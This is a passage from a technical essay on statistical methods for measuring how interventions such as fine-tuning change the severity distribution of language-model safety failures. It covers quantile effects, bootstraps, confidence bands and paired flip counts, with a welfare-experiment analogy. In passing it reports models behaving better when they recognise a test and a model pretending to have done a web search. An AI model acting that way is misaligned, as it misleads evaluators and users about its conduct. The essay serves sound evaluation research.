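The model helps fully with more than a third of harmful requests in the first case and never gives the worst kind of answer in the second. The published distribution matches neither case. Almost all responses scored 1 before fine-tuning, and afterwards they spread across scores 2 to 5, with a substantial share at 5. Fine-tuning on two other harmless datasets left most responses at 1. Because the requests were the same before and after, this is good evidence of a real shift in severity, though the model was small and the data was built to cause the shift.

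The same experiments show how much a pass or fail mark can leave out. Wang and colleagues also counted a response as a failure if it contained no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Three models trained on the rewritten instructions plus some extra data had almost the same failure rate:

| Extra training data | Failure rate | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 dialogue summaries | 95% | 2.43 |
| 1,500 mathematics problems | 95% | 2.00 |
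| 2,000 dialogue summaries | 96% | 1.90 |

Each row is one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference in severity. The last row also shows a flaw in the failure mark. A mean of 1.90 is possible only if at least 10% of responses scored 1, yet only 4% contained a refusal phrase. At least 6% therefore counted as failures even though the judge gave them the safest score.

### Failure probabilities for single prompts

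Evaluators can also send each prompt many times and record the share of responses that fail. This share estimates the prompt's failure probability, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its quantiles across prompts are informative. Repeated sampling also shows whether an average failure rate of 2% comes from every prompt failing 2% of the time or from 2% of prompts failing every time. In the first case, any user may occasionally see a failure. In the second, most users never see one, but anyone who sends one of the failing prompts always does.

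One response per prompt is not enough for this. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out, the estimate for a single prompt is then either 0 or 1, which brings back the problem with pass or fail marks.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. Another model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. In one model, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable by Larsen's measure, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

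Larsen recommends sampling one response per prompt when the model always picks its most likely next word, three when there is a little randomness, and more than three when there is a lot. This is reasonable for finding out whether a model usually refuses a request, but it is not enough for measuring a tail, because a model that refuses 95% of the time will usually get the verdict "refuses" however many responses are sampled.

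Sampling too few responses per prompt also makes the tail look worse than it is. Suppose every prompt has a failure probability of exactly 5%. With 20 responses per prompt, 36% of prompts would show no failures, and the 0.99 quantile of the estimates would be 20%. With 100 responses, that quantile would be 11%, still more than twice the true value.

Averages call for the opposite design. If an evaluator draws N prompts at random and samples m responses to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

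(1/N) × [variance of p across prompts + (mean of p(1 − p))/m]

where p is now the failure probability of a single prompt. For a fixed total of N × m responses, this is smallest when every response goes to a new prompt. A team that wants both an average and quantiles may therefore need two sets of prompts.

Decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words, also affect the results. The main one is temperature. At 0 the model always takes the most likely next word, and higher values add randomness. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the failure rate rose from about 5.4% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. Larsen, however, found the least full compliance at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses became less coherent. Since the direction of the effect is hard to predict, it is safest to test with the settings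 users will get. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests in Larsen's tests changed label between runs, because of rounding in the hardware and inconsistency in the grader.

### Responses, prompts, conversations and users

The same responses can give different results depending on what counts as one case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four closely related prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single responses right, but their chance of getting 16 responses right in a row, four for each prompt in a family, averaged 86%.

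The test measures correctness and not safety, but the arithmetic is the same if "correct" becomes "safe". Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Treating the higher setting as an intervention gives five different effects from the same responses:

| What has to be correct | Low effort | High effort | Change (points) |
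|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 responses to a family | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| At least one of 4 responses to a prompt | 95.6% | 97.0% | +1.4 |
| A single response | 90.9% | 95.6% | +4.7 |
| All 4 responses to a prompt | 84.4% | 93.8% | +9.4 |
| All 16 responses to a family | 63.1% | 80.5% | +17.4 |

Each row suits a different question. Scoring single responses measures how often users will see a failure. Requiring every response to be safe is the better test when someone can keep retrying a harmful request until the model complies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that the share of harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% with one response per request to 74.0% with 10,000.

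An evaluator cannot calculate one row from another without knowing how the failures cluster. The five best models averaged 96.9% correct. If their errors had fallen at random, the chance of 16 correct responses would have been 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%. The actual figure was 86% because the errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time.

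Clustering matters even more when each case is a user. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each and one response in 1,000 fails, which makes 100 failures. If the failures fall at random, about 95 people see at least one, but all 100 could also happen to one person. That might be far more dangerous if the person is in a crisis, and we can only detect it with data that links messages to users.

Conversations are useful to score because some failures build up over several messages. They are harder to compare, since users respond to what the model says and the two versions soon face different messages. Williams and colleagues avoid this by keeping the earlier conversation fixed and generating and grading only the next response. In early trials, generating several new turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. However, their method would miss a failure that develops over several of the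 new model's own replies. It also gives long conversations more weight, because it samples user messages at random and long conversations contain more of them.

### Prompts from real use and prompts chosen to be hard

Prompts sampled from real use show how often a failure is likely to occur after release, while hard prompts show whether the model can still fail and what happens under pressure. In OpenAI's forecasts described earlier, real conversations predicted whether a failure would become more or less common much better than hard prompts did.

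Williams and colleagues were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were better in only 11 of 20 categories than simply guessing that nothing would change. In one type of failure, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. An evaluator who samples real prompts should therefore also reproduce the product's tools and settings.

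Real prompts also have the advantage of not looking like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a conventional evaluation will underestimate its failures.

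Teams without access to real conversations can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their estimates were within about a factor of three of the real failure rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for failures related to agentic work. The direction of a change matters more than the exact rate when measuring an intervention, and WildChat predicted direction only modestly well. Williams and colleagues found that it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

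The main danger in choosing hard prompts is selecting those the old version failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the old version would do better on a second try, and a new version will seem to improve even if nothing has changed. Sampling fresh responses from the old version for the comparison removes this error, but the prompts will still be biased toward the old version's particular weaknesses unless they are chosen using other models. Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that at least one model in a small panel had failed, but 16 of the 18 models they evaluated came out after they finished collecting prompts.

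A test also needs harmless prompts, because harmful ones alone can't show whether a model refuses too much. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer their rewritten instructions with a fixed refusal. The trained model scored perfectly on the harmful requests but also refused all 200 of the ordinary instructions used as a check, compared with 3% before training. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, it reported both safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals.

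### Weights

Different weights turned one set of OpenAI results into an improvement of anywhere from 13.2 points to 0.07, so evaluators should choose them to fit the question:

| Weights | Question they answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic | How often will users see a failure? | Rare categories almost disappear |
| Equal for every category | How well does the model do across the whole policy? | The result depends on how someone divided the categories |
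| Traffic multiplied by harm | How much harm will failures cause? | Someone has to estimate the harm of each failure |

When every category has equal weight, the average depends on how the categories are divided. OpenAI's table has two categories for self-harm and one for extremism, so an equal average counts self-harm twice as much as extremism. Merging the two self-harm categories would change the average even if the model stayed the same.

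The number of prompts in a category does not have to match its weight. A team can test many prompts from a rare category and correct for this afterwards. If category k makes up a share wₖ of traffic and contributes mₖ responses to the test, each of those responses gets the weight wₖ/mₖ, and the distribution function for all traffic is

F(s) = Σ wₖ Fₖ(s)

where Fₖ is the distribution function within the category. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for failures too rare to appear in a random sample. The correction works only if the prompts are a random sample of that category's real traffic. Nobody knows how common a prompt written by a tester is in real use, so hard prompts need a separate report.

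The formula also shows that a change within category k can change F(s) by at most wₖ. A change in a category that makes up 0.2% of traffic will therefore hardly ever affect the 0.99 quantile of all traffic. For rare categories, quantiles are more useful when computed within each category.

### A plan for a made-up evaluation

Writing these choices down lets others check that the results did not influence them. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses and fixed their graders and predictions before they looked at GPT-5.4's real failure rates. They disclosed that the predictions reflected a change they made to their method after the model's release.

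Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a homework chatbot for teenagers on tutoring conversations. Its plan might read:

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does fine-tuning change how often or how severely the chatbot breaks its content policy? |
| Categories and traffic shares | Self-harm 0.2%, sexual content 0.5%, dangerous or illegal acts 0.8%, everything else 98.5% |
| Prompts | 300 random real prompts from each of the three sensitive categories, 5,000 from everything else, and 200 hard prompts reported separately |
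| Outcome | Severity from 0 to 3 for every response, plus unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts |
| Thresholds | Share of responses scoring at least 1, at least 2 (the main result) and 3 |
| Samples per prompt | 50 from each version for sensitive and hard prompts, 1 for everything else |
| Quantiles | 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95 of the per-prompt probability of scoring at least 2, within each sensitive category |
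| Weights | Traffic shares for the overall failure rate |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, with the product's own instructions and length limit, for both versions |
| Grader | The same model and grading instructions throughout |
| Changes to the plan | Dated and explained in the report |

The plan leaves out the 0.99 quantile because only three of 300 prompts would lie above it, compared with 15 above the 0.95 quantile. Measuring much rarer failures would require a larger or differently designed test. The plan also makes 18 comparisons (three thresholds and three quantiles in each of three categories), so at the usual 5% significance level about one would look like a real change even if fine-tuning had no effect.

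## Estimating the effect at each point of the distribution

After grading the responses of both versions, an evaluator has two lists of severity scores. The quantile effect compares the scores at the same place in each list. If Q_before(q) and Q_after(q) are the q-quantiles before and after the intervention, the quantile effect is

QE(q) = Q_after(q) − Q_before(q)

The threshold effect keeps the score fixed and compares shares. It is the change in the share of scores above s:

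TE(s) = [1 − F_after(s)] − [1 − F_before(s)] = F_before(s) − F_after(s)

Economists often report F_after(s) − F_before(s), which is the same quantity with the opposite sign, and call it a distributional treatment effect. When higher scores mean more harm, a positive QE or TE means the model got worse at that point.

### Horizontal and vertical gaps

Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts, scored from 0 to 100, and sort each version's scores from lowest to highest:

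| Place in the sorted list | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 900 | 10 | 9 |
| Next 90 | 30 | 31 |
| Highest 10 | 60 | 99 |

The mean falls from 12.3 to 11.88, which looks like a small improvement. The quantile effects are −1 at the 0.5 quantile, +1 at the 0.95 quantile and +39 at the 0.995 quantile.

Both kinds of effect are visible on a graph of the two distribution functions, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of prompts on the vertical axis. Each function rises in steps to 0.90, then 0.99, then 1. At a height of 0.995, the "before" function is at a score of 60 and the "after" function is at 99, so the quantile effect is the horizontal gap of 39. At a score of 60, the "before" function is at 1 and the "after" function is at 0.99, so the threshold effect is the vertical gap of 0.01.

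Threshold effects depend heavily on the choice of threshold:

| Threshold s | Above s before | Above s after | Threshold effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 10% | −90 |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 30 | 1% | 10% | +9 |
| 50 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 60 | 0% | 1% | +1 |

An evaluator who looked only at the threshold of 50 would find no change, although the ten highest scores rose from 60 to 99. Looking only at the threshold of 30 would exaggerate the problem, because most of the nine points come from scores that rose by 1. However, a threshold effect can be interpreted using only the order of the scores, while a quantile effect of +39 is hard to interpret unless the distances between scores are meaningful too.

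Threshold effects also have to be calculated as shares of all responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* plots severity this way in an appendix, but its main text plots severity as a share of unsafe responses, which can rise even when severe failures are no more common. Suppose 1,000 responses include 90 mild failures and 10 severe ones, and an intervention removes 80 of the mild failures and none of the severe ones. Severe failures rise from 10% to 50% of all failures but remain 1% of all responses.

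### The average effect as a sum of quantile effects

The average effect is the integral of the quantile effects, or in other words their average over all q:

average effect = ∫₀¹ QE(q) dq

To prove this, we sort a list of N scores as y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ y_N. For any q above (i − 1)/N and up to i/N, the q-quantile is yᵢ. The graph of Q(q) therefore consists of N bars, each 1/N wide, with heights y₁ to y_N. Its area is (y₁ + … + y_N)/N, which is the mean. The "after" area minus the "before" area is therefore both the average effect and the integral of QE(q), even if the two lists have different lengths.

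The result also holds for any two distributions with finite means. If U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then Q(U) is at most s exactly when U is at most F(s), which has probability F(s). So Q(U) has distribution F, and its average, ∫₀¹ Q(q) dq, is the mean of F.

In the severity example, the integral has three pieces:

0.90 × (−1) + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 39 = −0.90 + 0.09 + 0.39 = −0.42

which is 11.88 − 12.3. The effect on the highest 1% of scores is 39 times as large as the effect on the lowest 90%, but the lowest 90% have 90 times the weight.

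If scores can't be negative, summing the threshold effects over all scores s also gives the average effect. In the example, TE(s) is −0.90 between 9 and 10, +0.09 between 30 and 31, and +0.01 between 60 and 99, which gives the same three pieces. Both sums measure the area between the staircases, one using horizontal strips and the other using vertical strips.

The safety-trained Qwen-3.5-4B described earlier, whose share of harmful responses fell while its 0.90 quantile rose, shows the same pattern across the distribution. Entesari and Fazlyab published these quantiles of the classifier's harm probability:

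| Quantile | Before | After | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.094 | −0.067 |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.164 | −0.084 |
| 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.296 | −0.069 |
| 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.504 | −0.027 |
| 0.90 | 0.707 | 0.738 | +0.031 |
| 0.95 | 0.824 | 0.867 | +0.043 |
| 0.99 | 0.938 | 0.961 | +0.023 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an average effect of about −0.04. The quantiles above 0.90 contribute only about +0.003 to that average, so the increase at the top would be almost impossible to see from the mean alone. All three positive effects come from the highest 70 or so of 700 scores, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

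### A welfare reform with an average effect of $14

Statisticians proposed this kind of comparison half a century ago. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, showed that essentially one function gives the amount to add to each outcome to turn one distribution into another. That amount generally has to vary with the outcome. Erich Lehmann suggested the same comparison at about the same time. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, it extended the idea to treatments with more than two levels and to models with several variables.

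These comparisons measure a treatment's effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Firpo (2007), in *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Quantile Treatment Effects*, developed a method for data in which treatment was not randomly assigned. It estimates each person's probability of treatment from recorded characteristics and uses it to make the groups comparable, though it cannot correct for unrecorded differences. An evaluator would need something similar to compare ordinary conversations from before and after a model update, since the users and topics may also have changed.

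Connecticut's Jobs First program shows how much an average can hide, even in a randomized experiment. In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006) compared the program with Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American cash welfare program until 1996. Under AFDC, a woman's benefits fell as she earned more. Jobs First let her keep her full benefits as long as she earned less than the poverty line, but usually for only 21 months.

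Economic theory predicts that such a reform will affect women differently. Women without jobs have a reason to start working. Some women who earn a little more than the poverty line have a reason to work less, so that they qualify for benefits. After the time limit, women who would otherwise have stayed on welfare lose their payments, and only some of them earn enough to make up for the loss.

The research organization MDRC randomly assigned 4,803 women, 2,396 to Jobs First and 2,407 to AFDC, and collected data on them for about four years. Bitler and colleagues measured each woman's quarterly income as the sum of her earnings, cash welfare and food stamps. In the first seven quarters, before anyone reached the time limit, Jobs First raised average income by $294 a quarter. In the last nine quarters, the average effect was $14 a quarter, with a standard error of $78, because Jobs First raised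 average earnings by $112 but reduced average benefits by $98.

The distributions for those last nine quarters look quite different from each other:

| Quantile of quarterly income | AFDC | Jobs First | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.20 | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| 0.30 | $1,300 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| 0.40 | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$100 |
| 0.50 | $2,350 | $2,400 | +$50 |
| 0.60 | $2,850 | $3,050 | +$200 |
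| 0.70 | $3,500 | $3,800 | +$300 |
| 0.80 | $4,500 | $4,650 | +$150 |
| 0.90 | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |

Bitler and colleagues estimated the effect at each quantile from 0.01 to 0.97. The effect was zero up to 0.18, negative for the next 24 quantiles and positive from 0.48 to 0.88. At the 0.30 quantile, the loss of $300 was almost a quarter of income under AFDC. Comparing average effects for high school dropouts and other women did not reveal this pattern.

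The evidence that low incomes fell is moderately strong. Ten of the estimates were significantly negative and 25 were significantly positive. If Jobs First had no effect, a loss as large as the biggest one between the 0.19 and 0.38 quantiles would occur about 2% of the time. A second test, of whether any effect in that range was negative, gave weaker evidence (p = 0.075). The range seems to have been chosen to match the pattern in the estimates, which would make both results look somewhat stronger than they are.

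Women had no recorded income in 18.0% of quarters under AFDC and 19.1% under Jobs First, so the lowest 18 quantiles were zero in both groups and the estimated effects there were zero. This doesn't prove that the program had no effect on the poorest women, because some women with no recorded income may have moved to another state, worked off the books or relied on relatives. When Bitler and colleagues dropped all quarters after a woman's last recorded income, the rest of the pattern stayed much the same. A safety test usually has a longer stretch of zeros, because both versions of the model handle most prompts without harm.

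Bitler and colleagues also calculated effects at the 0.98 and 0.99 quantiles but left them out of their graphs because the estimates were too noisy. The omission mattered little because their main concern was women with low incomes. In a safety evaluation, the highest quantiles contain the most severe failures, so leaving them out would remove the most important part of the curve.

### From two lists of scores to an interval

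The calculation itself is short. For a test in which both versions answer the same N prompts once, the steps are:

1. Sort each version's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Find the q-quantile in each list, which is the score at position N × q, rounded up.
3. Subtract the "before" quantile from the "after" quantile.
4. Draw N prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep both versions' scores for each one. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on this new set.
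5. Do this 1,000 times and sort the 1,000 effects. The 26th and the 975th are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

Steps 4 and 5 are a bootstrap, which uses repeated draws from the data to estimate how much the result would vary from one test set to another. Bitler and colleagues used the same procedure with 90% intervals.

Each draw has to take a whole prompt with all its responses. A test with 50 responses to each of 300 prompts has 15,000 responses but only 300 independent prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Drawing single responses would make the interval much too narrow. Bitler and colleagues had 42,957 quarterly incomes from 4,773 women, so they drew women and kept all the quarters for each one. In a study of health insurance in Oregon, Chernozhukov and colleagues kept households together. If a test is built from families of similar prompts, the family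 is the natural unit to draw.

The evaluator keeps the two versions' scores on each prompt together because a prompt that is hard for the old version is often hard for the new one as well. A draw with too many hard prompts therefore raises both quantiles, and the error partly cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Drawing prompts separately for each version would lose this cancellation and usually make the interval too wide.

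If prompts have different weights, the evaluator adds up the weights in order of score until they reach the share q of the total, instead of counting positions. Bitler and colleagues used weights because the women assigned to Jobs First had, by chance, earned $107 less per quarter than the control group before the experiment. The weights made the two groups almost identical on the characteristics recorded in advance.

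A bootstrap over prompts doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. If the claim is about a training method rather than one particular model, the evaluator also has to repeat the training.

### A band that covers the whole curve

A 95% interval is reliable for one quantile chosen in advance. Someone who plots 97 quantiles with separate 95% intervals should expect about five of them to miss the true value. Neighboring quantiles depend on nearly the same scores, so the misses tend to cluster and can easily look like a real effect on one part of the distribution.

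A simultaneous confidence band solves this by covering the entire curve with 95% probability. Chernozhukov and colleagues build one from the distribution functions:

1. Bootstrap F_before(s) and F_after(s) at every score s, and use the draws to estimate a standard error at each score.
2. In each bootstrap draw, measure how far the new functions are from the original ones, in standard errors, and record the largest distance at any score for either version.
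3. Find the number c that 95% of these largest distances do not exceed.
4. Draw a band of c standard errors above and below each distribution function.
5. Read each band sideways to get a range for every quantile. The upper edge of the band gives the lowest plausible quantile, and the lower edge gives the highest.
6. Subtract the ranges. The smallest plausible effect is the lowest "after" value minus the highest "before" value, and the largest is the highest "after" value minus the lowest "before" value.

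If the 0.95 quantile is between 20 and 30 before the intervention and between 25 and 50 after it, the band for the effect runs from −5 to +30. Subtracting this way allows for the worst case in both directions, so the band can be wider than necessary.

In return, the evaluator can use the same band to answer several questions without choosing among them in advance. Doksum and Sievers, in *Plotting with confidence. Graphical comparisons of two populations*, ask, for example, whether the treatment helped everywhere, where it helped if not, and whether a single number describes the effect. If no horizontal line fits inside the band, the effect differs across quantiles, so the average alone cannot describe it.

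Bands become very wide at the extremes. The simplest one in Doksum and Sievers treats every quantile's position as uncertain by the same share of the distribution. For two separate samples of n prompts and 95% confidence, that share is about 1.36 × √(2/n). With 1,000 prompts per version it is 0.061, so the band has no upper limit for quantiles above about 0.94. Getting an upper limit at the 0.99 quantile would take about 37,000 prompts per version. On a scale that ends at 100, the missing upper limit becomes 100, which is no more informative than having no limit.

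For most purposes, Doksum and Sievers recommend a different band that adjusts for how much the distribution function varies at each point. It is wider in the middle and much narrower toward the ends. Dividing by the standard error, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do, has a similar effect. Neither band can make up for having only a handful of prompts in a tail.

### Tied scores and extreme quantiles

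Tied scores can make a quantile effect depend on one or two prompts. In the severity example, exactly 900 of the 1,000 scores are 10 before the intervention, so the 0.90 quantile is 10. If one of those prompts had scored 30, the quantile would be 30. A change in one prompt's score could likewise move the 0.90 quantile after the intervention from 9 to 31. If the two versions had answered separate samples of prompts, the estimated effect could be −21, −1, +1 or +21, depending on a single prompt in each sample.

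Researchers disagree about how much this matters. MDRC had rounded the income data to the nearest $50 or $100, which creates many ties. Bitler and colleagues still bootstrapped the quantiles directly because they judged that the rounding made little practical difference. That is reasonable for these incomes, since the steps between values are small. On a coarse severity scale, the band that Chernozhukov and colleagues build from the distribution functions is safer, because when the data have ties, the standard theory justifies bootstrapping the distribution function but not its quantiles.

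In *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui (2024) call quantile effects well defined only for continuous outcomes. This is stricter than necessary, because the q-quantile can always be defined as the lowest score that at least a share q of responses do not exceed. But they are right that threshold effects work equally well for every kind of outcome.

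Extreme quantiles are noisy even without ties. The standard error of an estimated quantile is roughly

√(q(1 − q)/N) / f

where f is the density of scores at that quantile, meaning how closely the scores crowd together there. In a long tail the scores are far apart, f is close to zero and the standard error is large.

In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the 470th score to about the 530th in sorted order, and these are usually close together. A similar interval for the 0.995 quantile runs from the tenth-highest score to the highest, which could be far apart, such as 60 and 99. For the 0.999 quantile, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts scores above the true value. A bootstrap cannot correct this because it never produces a score higher than the highest one in the data. An evaluator who needs quantiles this extreme has to test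 many more prompts or fit a statistical model to the tail.

### Getting more precision from the same test

Regression adjustment reduces noise by using information that predicts the outcome. In an ordinary randomized experiment, one group may by bad luck contain more high-risk cases than the other. If the researchers recorded the characteristics that made those cases risky, they can correct for the imbalance. For each group and each threshold s, the estimator of Byambadalai and colleagues amounts to

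adjusted share above s = actual share in the group − predicted share in the group + predicted share among all cases

The predictions can come from any machine learning model that estimates a case's probability of scoring above s. To keep a case from influencing its own prediction, Byambadalai and colleagues split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Poor predictions don't make the result more precise, but they don't bias it either, because the two predicted shares are equal on average when the assignment is random. After adjusting the share at every threshold, the evaluator can convert the shares into quantiles.

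*Regression Adjustment for Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Oka, Yasui et al., 2025) applies a similar method to two real experiments. In one, messages encouraging households to save water moved some from high to moderate use. In the other, health insurance reduced the share of people who never visited a doctor by 6.6 percentage points and raised the share with three to six visits. In both experiments, regression adjustment revealed effects that were not statistically significant without it.

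If both versions answer every prompt, there is nothing to gain from this. Each group then contains all the cases, so the two predicted shares are identical and cancel. The method is useful when a company assigns real users at random to the old or the new version. It could also help when experts can grade only some of the responses. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model produces 10,000 responses and experts grade a random 500, of which 4.0% exceed the severity threshold. A cheap classifier, which has scored all the responses, predicts 3.5% for those 500 and 3.0% for all 10,000. The adjusted estimate is

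4.0% − 3.5% + 3.0% = 3.5%

because the random 500 included slightly too many risky responses. The gain is probably smallest for the rarest failures, since the model that makes the predictions has few examples of them to learn from.

Researchers can also prevent an imbalance before the experiment starts, for example by redrawing the random assignment until the groups look alike on the recorded characteristics. Han and Wang (2026), in *Rerandomization for quantile treatment effects*, prove that under mild conditions this makes estimates of quantile effects more precise than a single random assignment does. But the estimates no longer follow a normal distribution, so the intervals have to account for the redrawing.

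### What a quantile effect means for a single prompt

The effect of +39 at the 0.995 quantile does not mean that the worst prompts got worse by 39. It compares the highest scores before the intervention with the highest scores after it, and these may belong to different prompts. Two different interventions could both produce the severity example:

| Prompts | Before | After, order unchanged | After, order changed |
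|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 99 |
| 90 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 60 | 99 | 9 |

Each "after" column contains 900 scores of 9, 90 scores of 31 and 10 scores of 99, so the quantile effects, threshold effects and average effect are all the same in both cases. In one case, the ten worst prompts got worse by 39. In the other, they improved by 51, and ten prompts that used to be mild got worse by 89. A developer would have to look for the cause in different places in each case.

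An evaluator who treats a quantile effect as the effect on the prompts at that quantile is assuming rank invariance, meaning that the intervention keeps the prompts in the same order from safest to worst. This might be roughly true of a change that makes a model more cautious about everything, but it is a poor assumption for fine-tuning. For example, training GPT-4o partly on insecure code moved questions with a coding cue from among the safest prompts to among the worst.

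Even without the assumption, the quantile and threshold effects describe how the distribution changed. This is enough for someone who wants to know how many severe failures there are but doesn't need to know which prompts cause them.

A positive quantile effect also proves that at least some prompts got worse. If no prompt's score had risen, no position in the sorted list could have a higher score than before. By the same reasoning, Bitler and colleagues could conclude, subject to statistical uncertainty, that Jobs First lowered some women's incomes, but they couldn't tell which women were affected. They also note that if only a few women lost income, their losses must have been especially large.

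A threshold effect also gives the minimum share of prompts that crossed the threshold. The change in the share above s equals the share of prompts that rose past s minus the share that fell back to s or below. If the share above 30 grows by 9 percentage points, at least 9% of prompts rose past 30. In the table, exactly 9% rose past 30 when the order stayed the same. When the order changed, 10% rose past 30 and 1% fell back. A threshold effect of zero could mean that no prompt crossed the threshold or that equal numbers crossed in each direction.

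Bitler and colleagues could not directly test whether the order had changed. An evaluator can test this by sending every prompt to both versions and sampling enough responses to distinguish real changes from chance.

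## Finding which prompts got better and which got worse

Unlike economists, who see each person either with or without a treatment, model evaluators can send the same prompt to both versions of a model as many times as they can afford. This lets them estimate what the intervention did to that particular prompt. If prompt i has failure probability pᵢ before the intervention and pᵢ′ after it, the effect on the prompt is

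dᵢ = pᵢ′ − pᵢ

The mean of the per-prompt changes in score is the average effect. The quantiles of these changes can differ from the quantile effects, because an intervention may change how the prompts rank by score.

### Counting new and repaired failures

The cheapest paired analysis needs only one response per prompt from each version:

1. Send every prompt to both versions, with the same settings and the same grader.
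2. Sort the prompts into a two-by-two table according to whether each version passed or failed.
3. Count the new failures (passed before, fails after) and the repaired failures (failed before, passes after).
4. Calculate the average effect, which is (new − repaired)/N, and report both counts next to it.
5. Use McNemar's test to check whether the difference between the counts could be due to chance.

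Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives this table:

| | Passes after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Passes before | 900 | 40 (new) |
| Fails before | 40 (repaired) | 20 |

The failure rate is 6% both before and after the intervention, so the average effect is zero. But two thirds of the later failures are on prompts that the old version passed.

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. If the intervention has no effect on the failure rate, each of these prompts is equally likely to be a new or a repaired failure, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that this many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real counts. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one across 20 test cases. Nine tosses split at least that unevenly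 about 4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.04. With 40 new and 20 repaired failures it would be 0.013, and with 40 of each it would be 1. McNemar's test therefore can't detect a change in which prompts fail, however many prompts are affected, if the numbers of new and repaired failures are equal.

It is good at detecting small net changes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version to check whether making a model cheaper to run had made it less accurate, and could distinguish drops as small as 0.3 percentage points from noise. The variance of the average effect in a paired test is

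[new rate + repaired rate − (new rate − repaired rate)²]/N

If a model gets half its answers right and an intervention changes 10% of its answers, treating the two runs as independent makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Pairing helps less when the two versions fail on mostly different prompts. In the table above, the standard error is 0.89 points with pairing and 1.06 without it.

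Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts whose result is unlikely to change, because they take compute to run but add no information about the net change. This makes sense when checking a compressed model but is risky when checking a fine-tuned one, because a new kind of failure would show up on prompts that the old version always handled safely.

### Flips in compressed models

New and repaired failures together are called flips. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed flips as a measure for models compressed to save memory. It mainly studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually judged compressed models by their accuracy on standard tests, which in most cases changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general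 knowledge, an 8-bit version of the Yi-6b chat model had the same accuracy as the original to two decimal places, even though 3.62% of its answers had flipped.

It is odd that the flips balance so well, because a disturbance can turn a right answer into any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that the model is less confident in its wrong answers. These tend to be close calls between two options, so a small disturbance changes them more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 5.0% of the originally right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. The published figures imply that about half of the wrong answers that changed became right, which was nearly enough to cancel the losses.

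Flips alone don't show that a model got worse. Dutta and colleagues call them only a warning that its behavior has changed, though the larger models with more flips also tended to do worse in a test of open-ended conversation. Kübler and colleagues object that flips often occur even when nobody has changed the model.

### Flips without any intervention

The objection matters because balanced flips are exactly what noise produces. If the same model answers a test twice, new and repaired failures are equally common on average. Two very different situations could lie behind the table with 40 of each:

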